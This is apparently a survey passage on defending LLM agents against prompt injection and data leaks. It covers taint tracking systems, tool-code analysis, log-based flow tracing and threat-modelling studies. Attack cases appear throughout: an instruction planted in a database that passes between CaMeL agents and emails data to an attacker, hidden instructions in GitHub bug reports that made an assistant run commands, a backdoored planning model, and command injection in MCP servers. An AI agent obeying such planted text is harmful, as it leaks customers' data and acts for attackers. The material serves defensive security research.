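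An outsider can also learn private information from an agent's choices without prompt injection. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, put true and invented records about a person on a shared page and asked an agent to clean it up. The records it refused to delete were the true ones. In a test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, 34.7% of the private items leaked this way with a defence that relied on the model's judgement. None leaked with FlowSeal, the team's own system, which checks every call that writes or shares something.

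If the email assistant could edit shared documents, a rival could send it a list of supposed customers and learn who the real ones were from the names it deleted. A permitted-readers check that covered only outgoing messages would miss this leak, because a deletion doesn't send any text. In Shim and colleagues' tests, FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.9% completed by the best of the other defences. But it still uses a language model, isolated from the conversation, to judge whether an output reveals a protected record.

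### Retries

Stopping a program can reveal a secret. If the program above stops when the balance is over 1,000 and finishes otherwise, anyone who learns whether it finished learns one bit about the balance. Most such systems tolerate a leak of that size. CaMeL, however, runs its interpreter inside an ordinary loop that doesn't track labels. When a program fails, the planning model receives an error message and writes another program.

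An attacker who could influence the new programs could halve the range of possible balances with each attempt, so ten attempts would be enough to tell 1,024 values apart. CaMeL censors its error messages to limit the leak, but with no formal guarantee. FIDES and FORGE also tell the model about refusals and let it continue, so a firm using either should consider what repeated refusals could reveal.

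Banning retries would close the channel, and in some settings it would prevent few tasks from being completed. In the FORGE tests on AgentDojo, FIDES's policy refused at least one action in 287 harmless runs, and the agent still completed the task in only 10. With the provenance policy, it did so in 36 of 151 such runs. Retries are more useful when the refusal includes instructions. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, agents had to get a supervisor's approval before looking up drug labels. They usually skipped this step, but after a refusal that explained the rule, they obtained approval and reached the right answer in all 15 trials.

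### Several agents

CaMeL protects a single agent by giving its planning model only trusted text. When one agent delegates work to another, the second treats the first as its user, so it trusts whatever the first one writes. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL:

1. A user asks the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants over Slack.
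2. A database agent returns the applicants' details, which include an attacker's planted instruction. Neither this agent's planning model nor the coordinator's sees the text, so both keep to their plans.
3. The coordinator's program puts the summary into a message to a third agent, which handles notifications.
4. The notification agent's planning model reads the whole message as its user's request. It sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the attacker.

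Each agent followed the rules, but the data lost its label when it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has the same weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message one agent sends another into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if they depend on the result of any tool. The data keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. On their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents worked by crossing from one agent to another.

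As with a single agent, untrusted data can still influence which branch of a plan runs. For example, whoever wrote a web page might determine which of two prepared requests a coordinator sends to another agent.

Taint tracking appears to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a second benchmark, which uses industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

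Multi-CaMeL works only if every agent uses it. The email assistant's firm can't make the supplier's agent preserve labels, so the firm would have to treat everything that agent returns as untrusted and hide it from the planning model.

### A proof and its assumptions

Garby and colleagues wanted a system whose label tracking has no gaps of the kind they found in CaMeL. In their programming language, LLMbda, every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. They proved a property called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to see, then the observer should see the same results with the same probabilities. The one exception is that a secret may affect whether a run finishes. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, the difference between what the observer sees in each is limited:

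Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2

Here Δ is the statistical distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, Δ is at most 0.03. For programs that always finish, Δ is zero.

The team checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The proof covers the same interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model, which rules out a mismatch between the theory and the code.

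They then built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its planning model first tests its programs on imitation data, where it can fail and retry without touching real secrets. Only a program that works on the imitation data runs on the real data. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. As with CaMeL, a fixed plan would have stopped most of these attacks anyway. In the 423 runs where the plan could have served the attacker, the attack success rate was about 0.5%.

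Both successful attacks targeted the task of paying a bill according to a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's program had endorsed the new contents. When Garby and colleagues removed the agent's ability to endorse data, attacks like this failed, but so did some legitimate payments. The share of harmless runs completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

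With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of harmless runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. But the agent had more freedom to complete the tasks, because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its planning model may decide for itself to endorse untrusted data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a proof lets an agent complete more tasks at the same level of security.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

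- The developer has labelled every data source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive action.
- The tools and data sources are part of the program. In the tests, the bank was a simulation written in LLMbda, and the proof doesn't yet cover interactions with outside services.
- The program doesn't endorse untrusted data. If it does, the proof no longer prevents that data from influencing trusted actions, though it still protects secrets.

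### False identities and poisoned models

The first of these assumptions fails if an attacker impersonates a source. If an impostor answers as the supplier's agent, the email assistant's program gives the impostor's quotes the supplier's label and treats the impostor as permitted to read anything the supplier may see. Every later check then works as designed but gives the wrong result. FORGE's guarantee has the same limit, because Palumbo and colleagues require the facts given to the rules, including identities, to be accurate. A firm therefore needs the defences against impersonation before it can rely on labels.

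Labels also don't cover what a model has learned from poisoned training data, and FIDES assumes that the model is trustworthy. If a backdoored planning model responds to a trigger in the account manager's own request, the program labels the resulting tool call as trusted.

Under the rule that accepts either a trusted action or permitted readers, the backdoored model could email customer records to anyone, because its call counts as trusted. If the firm required permitted readers in every case, the program would block that email, because the records keep their own labels whatever the model does. This stricter rule would be less convenient, since the firm would need an explicit exception for tasks such as sending the sales director a summary of customers' emails.

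Garby and colleagues point out that even a fully compromised model can't exceed the policies on LLMbda's tools, as long as its programs don't endorse anything. But a payment to an account number the model learned from poisoned data could comply with those policies, because nothing would mark the number as untrusted.

### Use in products

Few finished products seem to use this kind of tracking. An August 2026 article in SC Media, by a writer at the security company Sophos, found that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the pattern of keeping the planning model separate from a quarantined model. The article names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. It recommends measures companies can apply now, such as keeping passwords and access keys out of the agent's reach.

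Developers who build their own agents have more options. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, May 2026). This doesn't contradict the SC Media article, which covered ready-made agents. The announcement doesn't show how many developers have switched the feature on.

GitHub has adopted parts of the approach. Its MCP server includes code for labelling tool results as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. This code only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces policies (pkg.go.dev, *ifc*, 2026). A firm that connected its agent to such a server would still need something to read the labels and act on them.

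GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting for automated work on software projects that shows an agent only content from people with an established relationship to the project. An equivalent setting would let the email assistant read only emails from existing customers. That would block the stranger with the malicious PDF, but it would also block every new customer, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over a customer's account.

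## Tracing taint in an agent's code and in its logs

Run-time tracking relies on tool descriptions, because the agent program can't see what happens inside a tool. The firm has to go by these descriptions when it labels a tool's results or decides who will receive a file. A team can also trace data before deployment, by reading the agent's source code to work out where data could go, and after a run, by reading the log to work out where it went.

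### Descriptions that don't match the code

A model picks tools by their descriptions and never sees their code, and MCP has no built-in check that the two agree. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, count a tool as mismatched if either of these conditions holds:

F(code) ≠ F(description)

E(code) ⊄ E(description)

F is what the tool does for the user, and E is the set of its side effects, such as writing files or sending data elsewhere. A tool may have fewer side effects than its description lists, but not more.

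The team extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python and had a language model compare each tool's description with its code. The model's answer depended on the wording of the question, so they asked both whether the description and code were consistent and whether they were inconsistent, and used a third query to settle disagreements. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.9%), and 35% of the servers had at least one mismatched tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

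Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, put the share of mismatched tools at 10% to 13%, based on this study and a similar one. The higher figure may be more accurate. In a hand check, 8 of 200 tools that the model had flagged were fine, and 5 of 200 that it had cleared were mismatched. If those rates hold for the rest, about 13% of the tools with descriptions are mismatched.

Most mismatches concern what the tool does. In the most common kind, 35% of the total, the description overstates the code's behaviour. One tool for a trading exchange was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order, but it placed the order directly. About a quarter of mismatches are undeclared side effects. One tool, described as converting PDFs on the user's own computer, uploads them to an outside service. A firm that chose this tool to keep its customers' PDFs in-house would draw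 its trust boundary in the wrong place.

Many mismatches arise because a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description. The problem may then be something the description leaves out, whereas in tool poisoning the description contains a malicious instruction. A scanner that reads only descriptions can't detect the omission. If the firm wrote its own description, it would leave out the same thing.

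### How ACaM reads an agent's code

Santra and colleagues use the term "capability laundering" for cases where an agent can do something dangerous that none of its tools' descriptions mention. Checking the tools one at a time may not reveal this. In their example, two tools each look harmless but together leak a secret access key. The first, `get_news`, fetches headlines. It reads the access key for the news service and saves it in a shared store, next to the user's language setting. The second, `sync_prefs`, sends everything in that store to an outside service that keeps the user's preferences, so the service receives a key it doesn't need.

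Ordinary code analysers, such as Pysa and Semgrep, are poor at finding such chains. They assume that the code determines which parts of a program call which others. In an agent, no line of code calls `sync_prefs` after `get_news`, because the model selects each tool during the run. Analysers also usually look for places where outside data enters a program, such as the addresses of a website's pages. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) reports that they often don't recognise the code that registers a tool on an MCP server as one of these places.

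ACaM, from researchers at Pennsylvania State University and IBM, combines code analysis with a language model in five stages:

1. Map the agent. ACaM divides the code into components, which are the control loop, the tools and their helper functions. It then finds the channels between them, such as shared variables, files and network connections, and labels each channel public, internal or secret. In the example, the access key starts as secret, the shared store as internal and the two network connections as public.
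2. List the questions. ACaM has 19 fixed questions about every component, such as whether it reads a secret or runs generated code. The language model adds others that suit the particular agent. In the example, it adds the question of whether a secret passes between the two tools through the shared store.
3. Follow the data. Code analysis traces data through each component, taking those that write to a channel before those that read from it. Since `get_news` writes the key to the shared store, the store's label rises to secret before the analysis reaches `sync_prefs`.
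4. Fill in the answers. The code analysis settles every question that a component's own code can answer. The model answers the rest, and its answers can be conditional. For instance, `sync_prefs` leaks a secret only if `get_news` has written one to the shared store.
5. Resolve the conditions. ACaM passes answers from component to component until nothing changes. Because `get_news` does write a secret, ACaM now records that `sync_prefs` may leak one.

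The result is a graph of the whole agent. A conventional program searches the graph for nine dangerous patterns, including a path from a secret to an outside address. In the example, that path runs from the key through `get_news`, the shared store and `sync_prefs` to the preferences service.

ACaM tracks secrets leaving the agent separately from untrusted data entering it. Web text is public, the lowest of the three labels, so if a tool mixed it with a secret, a single label would become "secret" and no longer show that part of the text was untrusted. FIDES uses two labels for the same reason.

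#### Why the model may only raise a label

In the first stage, fixed rules and the language model each propose a label for every channel. ACaM keeps the stricter of the two, so the model can only make the rules' label stricter. A label that is too strict may cause a false alarm, which wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but one that is too lax can hide a leak. Language models also tend to accept a tool's description as true, and it may be wrong. For similar reasons, the model can't change an answer that the code analysis has settled in the fourth stage.

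ACaM still relies on the model for some decisions, and a wrong one could hide a leak. In the example, `get_news` also sends the key to the news service, and the model correctly classifies this as an ordinary login. But a malicious tool could send a key to an address that only looks like a login service. If the model classified that as a login too, ACaM could miss the leak.

#### Results on 43 agents

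Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public code repositories. To measure accuracy, they annotated 24 agents by hand: 10 from the collection and 14 modified copies in which they had hidden leaks. They scored the answers to the 19 fixed questions with F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported items that are correct) and recall R (the share of true items that the method reports):

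F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

ACaM's macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, was 98.3%, compared with 93.4% without the language model. Language models alone reached 81.4%, even with the best of 12 set-ups chosen for each agent.

For the 14 modified copies, the researchers tested whether ACaM could reconstruct each leak, including which secret escaped, by what route and where it left. ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1, compared with 0.903 for the best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The language models usually identified the secret and the exit, but they failed to give the full route 40% of the time, against 7% for ACaM. Ordinary analysers scored at most 0.342. When the researchers told Pysa to treat the agent's model as a function that passes on everything it receives, Pysa's score fell to 0.225 because of the extra noise.

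The researchers planted these leaks themselves, and some ran through shared storage, which ACaM was designed to follow. The results on the 43 unmodified agents are therefore more informative about real software. ACaM found 123 critical paths, of which 107 could let an attacker run code and 16 exposed passwords or keys. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 paths exist in the code.

ACaM also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, which only a language model checked. Of these, 1,692 are routes by which untrusted text can reach an agent's model. Almost any useful agent has such routes, so this count is not very informative. Nobody knows how many flaws the 43 agents contain, so the study can't measure how many ACaM missed.

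An attacker can't always use a path found in the code, so the team built working exploits for ten of the findings. Two of them run the attacker's code when the agent loads a tampered file at start-up, before the model has done anything, so a safer model wouldn't prevent them, though the attacker would need permission to write to that file. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent's model, blunt attempts failed, but all ten exploits worked after the team phrased the requests more subtly. The team didn't test stronger models.

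#### What the analysis can't see

ACaM reads only Python source code. It can't examine a remote server whose code is unavailable, and it can't fully analyse code that is deliberately obscured or assembled while the program runs. It marks anything it can't resolve as unknown rather than safe, with one exception. If a program builds a file's name while running, ACaM can't determine which file the program will open, so it labels the contents internal and can miss a leak from a secret file.

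The small firm could analyse its own mail, records and notes servers, but not the attachment reader or the supplier's agent, because other companies hold that code. ACaM also makes the worst-case assumption that once one tool's output has tainted the prompt, the model could pass the taint to any tool it can call. For the email assistant, this would mostly repeat what the diagram shows, that any source can reach any sink. The useful findings would be connections that bypass the prompt, such as two tools that share a store.

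The firm would also have to repeat the analysis after each update, because a harmless package can turn malicious, as postmark-mcp did. ACaM couldn't have analysed that package, though, because npm distributes JavaScript, which ACaM can't read.

### Flaws inside tool servers

A non-malicious tool can still be dangerous if it handles its arguments unsafely. A taint-style flaw lets outside input reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query or a system command, without a proper check. SQL injection is the classic example. In an MCP server, the input is an argument that the model wrote, possibly influenced by an attacker's text.

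Suppose a stranger's email gives a customer name that contains a fragment of database code. The assistant passes the name to the record lookup tool, and if the tool inserts it directly into a query, the database runs the fragment. Run-time labels might not prevent this, because the rules that Kolluri and colleagues consider sufficient for most cases require no check on a tool that only reads data, yet this flaw could make a lookup delete data. The reliable fix is to use a parameterised query inside the tool.

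Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. Of these, 43 (81%) were taint-style flaws:

| Flaw | What the server does with the model's argument | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Puts it into a system command, so part of it runs as a command | 27 |
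| Path traversal | Uses it as a file path without checking that the file is in a permitted folder | 9 |
| Server-side request forgery | Fetches any web address in it, including private ones inside the company | 3 |
| Code injection | Runs it as program code | 2 |
| SQL injection | Puts it into a database query | 2 |

The flaws take a lot of work to repair. Among those that developers repaired, the average fix changed 204 lines of code in three or four files and came 37 days after the first public report. Of the 41 repairs the researchers could examine, four left the server exploitable. In one case, a tool that converts web pages to plain text would fetch private addresses on the company's own network. The developer added a filter to block them, but a user soon pointed out that the filter had known gaps.

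#### Finding the flaws by running the tools

A code analyser may report a dangerous path that no agent would take. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each path with a working agent. The program first traces tool arguments through the code to commands, web requests and file operations, and identifies the tool where each path starts. It then writes an ordinary-looking request to the agent and monitors the server to see how far the argument gets. The program rewords the request if the agent picks the wrong tool, and changes the argument if the server blocks it.

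Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 code repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One was in a popular agent that operates a computer, whose file-writing tool inserted the file's path into a command that ran with full administrator rights. The scan left out tools meant to run commands, since running a command isn't a flaw in those.

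Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for tools that an attacker can steer to files outside their proper scope. They too call this capability laundering. One example was in Anthropic's server for Git, a system that records the versions of a software project. The tool for adding a file to the next version accepted files from outside the project, and a second tool displayed their contents. An attacker who could influence the file path could use both tools to obtain a stored password.

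For each suspected flaw, Huang and colleagues placed a fake password file outside the folders that the tool needs, and did three tests:

1. They ran the attack without a sandbox, and it had to reveal the password.
2. They ran a normal request inside a sandbox limited to the folders the tool needs, and it had to work.
3. They ran the attack inside the same sandbox, and it had to fail.

They confirmed 150 flaws this way, which shows that a team can often contain this kind of flaw before anyone repairs the code, while keeping the tool working. The figure doesn't measure how often a sandbox fails, because they counted only flaws that passed all three tests.

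#### Warnings in the tool descriptions

Shi, Fu and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a defence that works without changing the server's code. It adds warnings about risky arguments to each tool's description and prompts the model to reconsider each call before making it. In tests with GPT-4o on 792 malicious requests, attacks succeeded at least once in 64% of cases without SpellSmith and in 0.13% with it.

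The warnings may matter less than these figures suggest. Asking the model to reconsider, without any warnings, reduced the rate to 3.2%, and adding warnings about the wrong type of flaw reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction seems to come from prompting the model to be careful. Since all 792 requests were attacks, the test doesn't show how many legitimate calls a more careful model would refuse. SpellSmith could protect a server while its developers fix it, but it relies on the model's judgement, which an attacker may be able to influence.

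### Reconstructing a flow from the log

An ordinary log may not show which email led the assistant to open a customer's record. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program designed to find such links after the run. It reads the user's requests, the tool calls with their arguments and results, the memory operations and the model's written reasoning. It looks for a path from each untrusted source to each sink, and distinguishes three kinds of flow.

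| Kind of flow | Example from the tests | Evidence that NeuroTaint looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Content reworded | A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in a memo, in its own words | Similar wording or meaning in the source and the memo |
| Decision influenced | A search result presents an outside address as part of a compliance procedure, and the agent sends its results there | Signs that the agent wouldn't have made the call without the search result |
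| Memory reused in a later session | An agent saves a confidential forecast and puts it in a report three days later | A label saved with the forecast, plus either kind of evidence above |

To detect rewording, NeuroTaint tries the simplest checks first. It can add a unique code to a source's text and see whether the code appears in a later tool call. If not, it looks for wording shared by the source and the call, then compares their meanings by converting both into vectors, as a retrieval store does. Finally, it compares the call with the source passage by passage, because one malicious sentence has little effect on the vector of a long web page.

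#### The counterfactual test

If none of these checks finds a match, the source may still have influenced the agent's decision. NeuroTaint considers a version of the run in which a neutral sentence, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source's text. If the agent would not have made the tool call in that version, or would have made it with different arguments, NeuroTaint counts the source as an influence on the call.

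NeuroTaint gives both versions to another language model, which predicts whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint doesn't run the agent again, and the confidence score that comes with the prediction is the model's own estimate.

The test also has a logical gap, because NeuroTaint removes sources one at a time when several could be responsible. If an attacker sends two emails and either would have been enough to cause the call, removing one doesn't prevent the call, so the test could clear both.

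#### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labels these flows, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sink, and in the other half it isn't. For comparison, they used a simplified version of FIDES that mostly flags any run in which a known source leads to a known sink.

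| | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Missed flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 16 | 13 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 | 106 | 92 |

The researchers designed the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is meant to detect. They also labelled it themselves, but finalised the labels before comparing the two systems. On two older benchmarks, which test only whether an agent did something unsafe, the systems scored almost the same.

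The baseline is also weaker than FIDES itself. It caught only 5 of the 30 flows that crossed between sessions or agents because it lost its labels when a session ended, whereas FIDES, as Costa and colleagues designed it, labels whatever a tool writes to storage. On four of the frameworks, the baseline never raised an alarm, which suggests that it didn't recognise their tools. Leaving those four out would raise its F1 only to about 0.58, so they don't explain most of the gap. The bigger reason is that the baseline is based on FIDES, which blocks calls that might be unsafe, while NeuroTaint tries to determine whether the source really contributed.

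NeuroTaint's false alarms may be a bigger problem in practice than its precision suggests. In 14 of the scenarios, the agent's output was on the same topic as an untrusted source but didn't draw on it, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. The email assistant keeps writing about the same few subjects, so its log would contain many cases like these.

A second model can remove many false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms, but it also dismissed 8 genuine flows.

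#### What the log has to contain

This kind of analysis requires the firm to keep the full text of emails, tool results and notes, which makes the log itself a store of customers' details. The log must also be hard to alter, because an intruder who can edit it could remove the email that started an attack, and NeuroTaint would then have nothing to trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do and finds that few report any way to detect tampering.

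Wang and colleagues also distinguish what caused an action from what justified it. If the assistant sends a report to the false auditor, the stranger's note caused the action, but nothing in the firm's records supports the claim that the auditor exists. NeuroTaint traces only causes, so somebody must also check the evidence for an action to decide whether it was legitimate.

### What each approach can prevent, detect or explain

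The three approaches differ in when they act and what they can observe. The table compares them on five problems the firm might face.

| Problem | Analysing the code | Labels at run time | Analysing the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A PDF makes the assistant email other customers' records | Shows in advance that the route exists | Prevent it by blocking the email | Can identify the PDF as the cause |
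| A false note sends reports to an "auditor" two weeks later | Shows that notes can influence emails | Prevent it if the note kept its label | Can trace the reports to the stranger's email |
| Two of the firm's own tools leak a key through a shared store | Detects the path, so the firm can remove it | Miss it, unless the firm also labels the store | Misses it, because the log shows only calls and results |
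| The lookup tool runs database code hidden in a customer's name | Can detect the flaw, so the firm can repair it | Prevent it only if the tool requires trusted arguments | Can link the odd name to an email, but not show what the database did |
| The company behind the attachment reader sells customers' PDFs | Can't read that company's code | Can only stop the firm from sending PDFs | Shows only that the firm sent them |

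Of the three methods, only labels can stop an attack in progress. Analysing the code can prevent an attack if the firm acts on the findings before deployment. Analysing the log happens too late to protect the first victim, but it can show which note to delete and which customers to warn. None of the three helps with the last problem, so the firm must rely on a contract or process the PDFs itself.

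Santra and colleagues suggest using ACaM's graph to generate the policies that run-time systems need, by working out the fewest permissions each tool requires, but they haven't built this yet. In the meantime, the firm could decide which data its run-time labels need to cover by using a list of the stores that each of its tools reads from and writes to.

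## The security expertise these methods need

Taint tracking is only as good as the labels and policies people write for it, and a threat model contains only the threats its authors recognised. A team using these methods has to make at least six kinds of judgement.

| Judgement | What the team must know | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How much detail to draw in the diagram | Where the software really stores data and sends it | Drawing all the servers as one box, which hides a store that two tools share |
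| Where to put the trust boundaries | Who can influence each part, even indirectly | Placing a memory inside the boundary when outsiders' text ends up in it |
| Whether something is a threat | Known attacks, and how an attacker could combine permitted steps | Checking each tool separately and missing a harmful chain |
| Which data and actions are sources and sinks | Which fields an outsider can write, and every side effect of each tool | Trusting a whole record when a customer typed part of it |
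| What a policy should allow | What staff and customers need to do, and how attackers get round rules | Writing a rule so strict that staff switch it off |
| When to relax a label | What an attacker could gain from a false value | Accepting an email's word that a customer has paid |

Labelling a source correctly can require knowing a small technical detail. Suppose the small firm labels the sender line of each email as trusted because its mail server checks where emails come from. The server can confirm the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, but senders choose their own display names. A stranger could put an instruction to the assistant in the display name, and the agent program would treat it as trusted text. Whoever writes the label has to know this and label the domain and the display name separately.

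Writing a policy also takes knowledge of the business. Suppose customers often ask the firm to send a report to a colleague too. A rule that allows only the address on file would block these requests, so the firm might allow any address at the customer's domain. That works for customers with their own domain, but for those who use a free email service, the rule would allow reports to go to anyone with an account there, including an attacker. The account manager might not think of this attack, and an outside security consultant might not know that some customers use free email.

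### Who writes the labels and policies

There seems to be little research on who does this work in practice. In the FIDES experiments, the researchers wrote the labels themselves and knew which attacks they would face. In a company, a tool's developer knows its fields, the staff know what customers ask for, and a security specialist, if there is one, knows the attacks.

The closest evidence comes from *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the design of OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, as of February 2026. OpenClaw relies heavily on allowlists, which are lists of permitted users, tools and actions. A list can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and complex rules decide which list takes precedence. Users may therefore write a valid policy that doesn't do what they intended. An audit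 can miss this error because the policy's only fault is that it differs from what the user wanted. This conclusion comes from studying the design, so it doesn't show how often users make such mistakes.

### Evidence of a shortage

Grofsky (2025), who built an automated threat modelling tool, cites a 2023 survey in which only 10% of IT leaders were confident that their organisation's threat modelling covered most of its applications. Lack of time may explain part of this, since a threat modelling session takes several people away from other work. Grofsky also cites an estimate of 3.5 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide, but this is less relevant because many of those jobs have nothing to do with threat modelling.

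The small firm's developers, who called prompt injection an eye-opener, didn't know about the attacks, but people who do know about them don't always use that knowledge. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them write security-relevant code with an AI assistant. None put a security requirement in the first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant risk in the interview. Years of experience didn't reliably predict who would do better. The task was coding, but a team could just as easily know about an attack and forget to look for it in a diagram.

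### How well people find threats

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) was the first to measure STRIDE's cost and effectiveness. In the study, 57 master's students in computer science analysed a newspaper publisher's online system. They worked in teams, mostly of four, after three lectures of two and a half hours each, which was more training than most practitioners at Microsoft had received. Each team drew a data-flow diagram and worked through a published catalogue of threats for each STRIDE category. Two security experts marked the results in the first two years, and one of them marked the results in the third.

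| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 10 | 4 |
| Security controls in the system | None | Logins and permissions |
| Parts in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Person-hours spent | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats per hour, not counting time spent writing them up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |

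The teams therefore missed about two-thirds of the threats, even though they had the catalogue. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that everyone forgot. They had the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the students. The catalogue listed 20 kinds of threat under denial of service alone, and the teams missed more threats in that category than in any other.

In the first two years, the best team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while the worst found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time didn't find more. The students rated every step as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. The teams that found threats hardest to identify tended to identify the most, perhaps because they better understood what the task involved, but that pattern is uncertain with only ten teams.

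STRIDE still seems to have helped. In the third year, the students wrote security requirements before and after the analysis. Every team initially assumed that some kind of login existed, but after the analysis they asked for strong passwords, encrypted connections and sessions that expire. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the system.

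The students were also looking for known kinds of threat in conventional software, so their results don't show how well beginners find threats missing from the catalogue. Beginners might do worse with an agent because the attacks are newer. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), a later study, measured speed and correctness but didn't count missed threats.

#### Who the analysts are

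Experts and beginners also seem to look for different threats. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) cites earlier studies in which experts spread their attention fairly evenly over the STRIDE categories, while non-experts mostly reported tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A beginner analysing the email assistant could easily overlook elevation of privilege, the category that covers a stranger's email exploiting the account manager's access.

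Tuma and Mbaka published a plan to replicate earlier STRIDE experiments and test whether students' gender, nationality and field of study affect the threats they find. The students would also estimate how many of the existing threats they had found, to test whether the overconfidence in the 2015 study is common. The publication contains no results.

#### Experts at a truck maker

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) studied seven people from the automotive industry, nearly all experienced in threat analysis. They worked in two teams to analyse a phone app that updates a truck's software, with three hours to draw the diagram and three to analyse it. One team used ordinary STRIDE, and the other used eSTRIDE, a version that first ranks the system's assets by importance and then follows only the most important ones through the diagram.

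The STRIDE team reported 27 threats, but 15 of them were too vague for the researchers to judge. One entry was "the phone can be hacked", with no explanation of how. The other 12 were correct, and four of those were high-priority. The eSTRIDE team reported 13 threats, all correct, including the same four high-priority threats and four more. The STRIDE team, though experienced, therefore missed at least half of the high-priority threats. Only one team used each method, so the difference could be due to the people and not the method.

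In an extended version of the study, also titled *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues added a company that develops self-driving technology, whose staff considered themselves security novices. Across the 15 participants at both companies, security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results. This is the best evidence against the view that threat modelling needs specialists, but it isn't conclusive because the two companies analysed different systems. The novices also knew their own system very well, which may have made up for their limited security knowledge.

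For the small firm, this suggests including the developer and the account manager in the analysis even if it hires a consultant, though their knowledge of the system can't fully replace an understanding of how the attacks work.

### Two penetration tests

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research report two such tests from 2025 on proprietary agent products. Both products had gone through stricter development and review than open-source agents usually do.

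The first product was an assistant that fixes bugs on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. When the owner of a project adds a special tag to a bug report, the assistant reads the report and the code, suggests a fix and can write it. The testers found several weaknesses:

- Anyone who could file a bug report could plant instructions in it. The site's formatting made it possible to hide the text from the owner while the assistant still received it.
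- When a report contained a false error message that didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. This could lead it to propose a harmful fix.
- Instructions in a report could get the assistant to run commands of the attacker's choice on the server that hosted it.
- From that server, the testers could reach stored copies of other projects that used the assistant.

An attacker could also practise first, because anyone could try the assistant on their own project and it gave detailed feedback on failed attempts.

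The second product was a platform for building agents. Users could write their own tools, and the platform ran the code with few restrictions because its developers expected users to add safeguards before deploying an agent. The testers took control of the environment where the code ran and found security certificates, internal addresses and data left over from earlier sessions, which might have exposed one user's files to another. The model also identified one piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway.

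#### Three assumptions

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The answers came down to three assumptions.

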